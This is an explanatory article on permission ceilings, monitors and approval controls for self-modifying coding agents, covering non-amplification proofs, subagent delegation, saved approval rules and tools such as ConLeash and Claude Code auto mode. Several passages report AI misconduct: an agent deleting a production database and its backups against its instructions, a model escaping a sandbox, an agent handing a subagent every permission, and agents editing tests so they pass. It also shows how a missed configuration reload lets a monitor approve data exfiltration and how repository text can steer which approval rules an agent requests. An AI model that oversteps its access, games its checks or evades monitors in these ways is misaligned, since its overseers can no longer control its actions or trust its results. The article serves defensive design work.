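| An administrator widens a token that the agent already uses | same | same | more |
| An administrator cuts off the sandbox's network access | same | same | less |

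The condition in the first row is important, because OpenAI's long-running model escaped from a sandbox that had held earlier models.

Changing an agent's instructions doesn't change its permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call. The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive operations, but nothing outside the model enforced them.

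The access that a task needs can also grow, shrink or change in kind. A task will need network access if the agent replaces a local test program with one that reports to an outside server, and it will need less access if the agent replaces an online check with a local one. A new plan might also need a remote service instead of a local password, so neither plan's access includes the other's.

If the harness automatically grants whatever access the agent's plan calls for, an attacker who can alter the plan can obtain any access the attack requires. Fixed permissions avoid this problem, but they will be too narrow for some tasks or broader than most tasks need.

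### A ceiling that the agent cannot raise

Zhang and Zhang propose a ceiling, like CapScope's, with access that can move beneath it. When a user issues a grant in their model, it fixes three things:

- the ceiling, *B*
- the initial active authority, *P*₀, which lies within *B* and is what the agent can use at the start
- a list of changes after which the grant remains valid, which they call the transition envelope.

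As the work continues, the software running the agent can propose a different set of effects. A monitor outside the agent then calculates the new active authority:

***P* = proposed authority ∩ *B***

A proposal that only removes access takes effect immediately. Any other proposal, including one that swaps one kind of access for another, must first meet a condition in the grant, such as a passing test run. Only the user can raise *B*, by issuing a new grant.

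The monitor separately checks whether each change to the agent or its task is on the list of changes. If one isn't, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is harmless.

Suppose Maya's grant has this ceiling:

***B* = {edit code, run tests, push to a feature branch}**

A feature branch is a separate line of work where developers make a change before merging it into the main version of the code. Maya lets the agent edit and test from the start. Her list of permitted changes includes adding a skill but not starting to push code.

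The agent adds a test skill that needs the network, and proposes all three effects in *B* plus network access. If the proposal meets the grant's condition, the monitor calculates

**{edit, test, push, network} ∩ {edit, test, push} = {edit, test, push}**

Adding a skill is on the list, so the grant continues, but the monitor refuses network access. If the proposal does not meet the condition, the agent is still limited to editing and testing. Either way, the new skill cannot reach the network, so it may not work.

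When the fix is ready, the agent moves from testing to pushing. Pushing is inside *B*, and by now it may be inside the active authority too. The monitor still suspends the grant, because Maya didn't list this change of phase. The suspension gives her a chance to read the code before it leaves her laptop. If she had listed the change, the agent could have pushed without asking.

The two checks are independent, so all four combinations can occur:

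| Event | On Maya's list? | New effects inside *B*? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a skill for faster local tests | yes | yes | The grant continues |
| It adds a skill that needs the network | yes | no | The grant continues without network access |
| It starts to push | no | yes | The monitor suspends the grant |
| It starts to deploy to the servers | no | no | The monitor suspends the grant |

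### The guarantee and its premises

Zhang and Zhang prove that if four premises hold, no change to the agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings users have issued. A protected effect is one the monitor is responsible for controlling. They call this result non-amplification.

Let Req(*a*) be the effects that the monitor attributes to an action *a* before it runs, and Eff(*S*, *a*) the effects that the action really has when the agent and its surroundings are in state *S*. For every action that the monitor admits,

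**Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B***

The first inclusion is the assumption that the monitor's estimate leaves nothing out. The second holds because the monitor admits only actions that fit within the active authority, and the third holds because the intersection removes everything outside *B*. Every protected effect comes from an admitted action, so it lies inside a ceiling.

The premises do most of the work in this proof, and each of them can fail in a coding agent:

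- **Complete mediation.** Every protected effect must pass through the monitor. A harness that checks only tool calls does not achieve this.
- **Sound estimates of effects.** The monitor may overestimate what an action does but must never underestimate it. If a push to a feature branch starts a pipeline that has secrets, the effects of pushing include everything the agent's code could do with them.
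- **Contained delegation.** Whatever access a subagent receives must also lie within a ceiling that the user issued.
- **A monitor outside the agent's control.** The agent must be unable to change the monitor, its stored grants or its logs.

Zhang and Zhang construct an example in which one missed change defeats the guarantee. The harness reloads its settings without notifying the monitor, and the new settings connect the test program to an outside server. The monitor's records still show no network tool, so it approves each test run. The monitor applies its rules correctly, but every run sends data out, and the number of runs has no limit.

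The theorem is useful for ruling out amplification. If the premises hold, the protected effects that the agent can produce under the grant all lie in *B*, so for those effects

***R* \ *A* ⊆ *B* \ *A***

If the reviewer has assessed everything in *B*, the right-hand side is empty and there is no amplification. So the reviewer can assess one fixed set of effects instead of reviewing the agent again each time it changes.

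The theorem doesn't show that an action serves the user's purpose, since an agent can push bad code to the right branch. It also applies to each effect separately, so it doesn't rule out harmful combinations such as reading a secret and then posting it.

Zhang and Zhang report no measurements, so they don't know how often such changes leave a grant out of date in real products, or how often their list would suspend harmless work. They suggest that researchers replay tasks with controlled changes and count both, along with any effects that fall outside the original grant and how often users have to approve a new one. For now, the theorem establishes what a company's monitor must cover, but not that any existing harness covers it.

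### When a ceiling bounds almost nothing

The guarantee also depends on how much *B* contains. Suppose Maya issues a grant with this ceiling, and her credentials are stored on her laptop:

***B* = {run any program under Maya's account, use the network}**

The agent can then do nearly anything Maya can, such as copying the customer database or publishing a release. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees little beyond keeping the agent within Maya's own permissions. Zhang and Zhang call the guarantee vacuous when a session has unrestricted access.

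A company can let an agent run any program and still meaningfully limit what the agent can do, if a sandbox confines the programs to the project folder and gives them no credentials or network access. The monitor in the theorem needs a safe overestimate of what an agent with a command shell could do, and the sandbox's limits provide one.

### Access earned through good performance

Some guidance for companies recommends giving an agent more freedom as it builds a record of good work. Zhang and Zhang accept this if the agent's freedom has an upper limit, but they object to raising the limit because of the agent's record, since the agent often produces the evidence in that record itself.

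Suppose a coding agent may push code only after all the tests pass, but it can also edit the tests. It can then always make them pass, so if an attacker controls the agent, this condition is no safer than letting the agent push at any time. The condition can still help against honest mistakes, since an agent that is trying to do the job properly usually won't push code that fails its tests.

A condition limits an agent more firmly if the agent cannot meet it alone, for example because it requires a colleague's signature or an evaluation on a server that the agent cannot reach. Similarly, if an agent can rise through several levels of autonomy to the top one through its own conduct, the scheme guarantees only what the top level guarantees, even while the agent is at the lowest level.

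Active authority also tends to rise over time, because evidence that once justified access continues to justify it. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any access the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This reduces the damage an accident could do, but not the worst case, because the agent can regain the access the same way it first earned it.

### What least privilege requires of a changing agent

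For an agent that can change itself, least privilege leads to four rules:

1. **The agent may give up access freely.** This cannot take it outside the ceiling, and a task often needs less access once a phase is over.
2. **Wider access needs approval from outside the agent.** Raising the ceiling always takes a new grant. Beneath the ceiling, a condition that the agent can meet by itself guards only against mistakes.
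3. **A subagent has no more access than its parent.** Otherwise an agent could get around its own limits by starting another agent.
4. **The agent cannot edit its own policy.** If it could, it could remove the other three rules.

Comparing a subagent with its parent is not enough for least privilege, because the subagent usually has a smaller job. Its access should also fit that job:

***P*(subagent) ⊆ *P*(parent) ∩ *N*(subtask)**

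If a coding agent may edit, test and push code, and it starts a subagent to find out which test fails, the subagent should only be able to run tests. In OpenAI's example, GPT-6 Astra gave a subagent every available permission. The subagent still had no more access than its parent, so a check that only looked for subagents with more access than their parents would have found nothing wrong.

Macaroons and other tokens that can only be narrowed can enforce such limits at services that accept them. Ending a subagent's access is harder. Zhou and Zhang note that a subagent can continue working after its parent has changed the plan. They describe VERA, a system that records who delegated access to whom. When someone withdraws a delegation, VERA lets a shared subagent keep its access only if another valid delegation supports it.

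In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier also checks each task that the agent hands to a subagent. Without this check, the agent's instructions would look like a request from the user. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results. These checks can catch a task that the user never wanted, but they do not by themselves narrow the subagent's access.

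Auto mode's default rules also require the classifier to block changes to the agent's own permission settings. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) reports that in June 2026, in the mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically, Claude Code began to ask before writing files that can run code. An agent could use such a file to run a command later that it is not permitted to run now.

A classifier is a weak way to enforce the fourth rule, because it can misclassify an action. In a test that Anthropic reports, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the agent's user had authorised. This problem does not arise if the settings are in a file that the agent's account cannot write to.

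### Saved approval rules

An agent's access can also grow through ordinary use, when its user chooses not to be asked again. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, describe this as growth of the set of actions that need no approval. Let *S* be the actions that the sandbox allows without asking, and *M*(*r*) the actions that match a saved rule *r*. The approval-free set is

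***F* = *S* ∪ *M*(*r*₁) ∪ *M*(*r*₂) ∪ …**

Saving another rule, *r*, changes it to

***F*′ = *F* ∪ *M*(*r*)**

Approving an action once adds nothing to *F*, but saving a rule adds every action the rule covers until somebody removes the rule. If Maya saves a rule for one exact command that formats her code, *F* grows by that command. If she saves a rule for every command that starts with `python`, the agent can run any Python program without asking, including programs it writes later for other tasks.

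Broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created a rule that allowed some shell commands. It puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow interpreters such as Python, which it describes as essentially equivalent, at another 43%. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Even if they are only of those with a rule, almost half of that group have let the agent run nearly anything. Anthropic can count its own users, so this is better evidence than studies of settings files that people happened to publish.

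When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends the rules it identifies as broad enough to let any code run, so that the classifier checks the commands they would have allowed. The settings file does not change, and the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic accepts that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

Growth in *F* may not meet the requirement for outside approval, even though the user has to approve each saved rule. Yang and colleagues found in October 2026 that text in a repository can influence which rule an agent asks its user to save.

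Users are also poor at spotting dangerous requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default. Even so, such a low refusal rate is strong evidence that human approval often fails as a safeguard.

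### Controls that respond to change

Several systems make a new access decision when the agent or its actions change. Progent does this when the policy changes, and ConLeash, designed by Li and colleagues, does it when a call goes beyond what the user has approved. *SkillGuard* (2026) controls skills, and *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) uses certificates to detect changes in an agent's tools.

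| Control | What leads to a new decision | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A policy update that would allow new calls | A tool that behaves differently behind a permitted call |
| ConLeash | A call outside the boundaries the user has approved | A call that its language model describes wrongly |
| SkillGuard | A skill's use of a permission that its declaration or the session does not allow | Harmful use of a permission that both allow |
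| Tool certificates | A change in the agent's tool configuration | A new phase, a new memory or a change inside a remote service |

In Progent, a language model first decides whether the policy needs an update, without seeing the result of the latest tool call, so an attacker's text in that result can't influence this decision. If an update would widen the policy, the company can have Progent refuse it, accept it or ask a person. Shi and colleagues found that automatic refusal blocked slightly more attacks than automatic acceptance, which they used for their main results.

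Progent also lets a company set fixed rules that no update can override. These are similar to a ceiling on permissions, but the changeable policy still decides whether to allow any call that the fixed rules don't cover.

ConLeash describes each tool call in four parts: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. A new call needs no approval if every part falls within a boundary the user has already approved. Otherwise, ConLeash offers the user a choice of boundaries to approve. If Maya's agent wants to read `src/dates.py`, she might allow that file, the `src` folder or the whole project. Her approval covers later reads within that boundary, but not deletions or files elsewhere.

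Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 partly synthetic sequences of calls, where it made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. They then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 calls in those sessions, 291 crossed a boundary, and ConLeash detected 278 of them. Permanent tool approval detected none, and Claude Code's auto mode stopped 6.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode and ConLeash do different jobs. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions, whereas ConLeash looks for actions the user hasn't approved, so the comparison is less damaging to auto mode than it looks. They also labelled the crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. The result therefore shows that ConLeash applies its definition reliably, but not that users would have objected to all 291 calls.

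ConLeash can also enforce rules that a user writes in ordinary language, such as never sending files from a certain folder outside the company. Later approvals cannot override these rules. In a study with 16 people, ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of their 48 rules, and the other three were too vague for it to interpret. It cannot yet express time limits, such as permission for today only, so the boundaries a user has approved can keep growing, much like the approval-free set.

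Each skill in SkillGuard has a manifest that declares the permissions it uses. The system checks the skill's behaviour against this manifest and the permissions granted for the session. In tests with three agent harnesses, SkillGuard reduced the success rate of attacks classed as obvious from 36.7% to 18.0%, and of those classed as contextual from 35.3% to 20.7%. Roughly one attack in five still succeeded, so a company would need other controls as well. The system also increased the amount of text the model processed by 24.7% on average. *SkillGuard* calls for more precise permissions, including lists of allowed values for some high-risk ones.

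A tool certificate contains a hash, a short code calculated from the agent's complete tool configuration. If the agent adds a tool, the code no longer matches and the certificate becomes invalid. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* reports that the basic version takes about 97 microseconds to verify, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Zhang and Zhang argue that a matching configuration doesn't prove that a grant should continue, and that a grant can sometimes continue without one. The certificate stays valid if a tool changes but its description doesn't, and a harmless update to another tool would invalidate it.

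### The costs of a fixed ceiling

A low ceiling stops an agent from adapting in useful ways. Suppose the outside test service in the earlier example would have found Maya's date-handling bug in seconds. The monitor would still block the agent's network access, and the agent would have to find a slower method or ask Maya for a new grant. If she raises the ceiling to avoid such interruptions, the guarantee weakens. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for setting the ceiling.

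Choosing a permission ceiling is especially difficult when a task has no single smallest set of permissions. Allowing two alternative plans grants more permissions than either one uses, but allowing only one prevents the agent from switching if that plan doesn't work. The user could choose between the plans at that point, but this requires another prompt.

Maya faces a similar compromise when she lists the permitted changes. If she lists very few, the monitor will keep suspending harmless work, and she may start to approve new grants without reading them. If she lists nearly everything, the grant will remain valid even when the agent differs greatly from the one she approved.

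ConLeash suggests that broader choices can reduce the number of prompts without giving the agent unlimited access. The study's 16 participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered a whole tool. Their earlier choices covered 41.9% of tool calls. The study was small, and its tasks were short compared with days of ordinary work.

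Asking for wider access at the right moment may also help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to approve individual actions. Users probably rejected some of the plans because they were poor solutions, so the difference doesn't prove that users check plans for security risks. But it suggests that they pay more attention to plans, so a change of phase, such as the move from testing to pushing, is a sensible time to ask.
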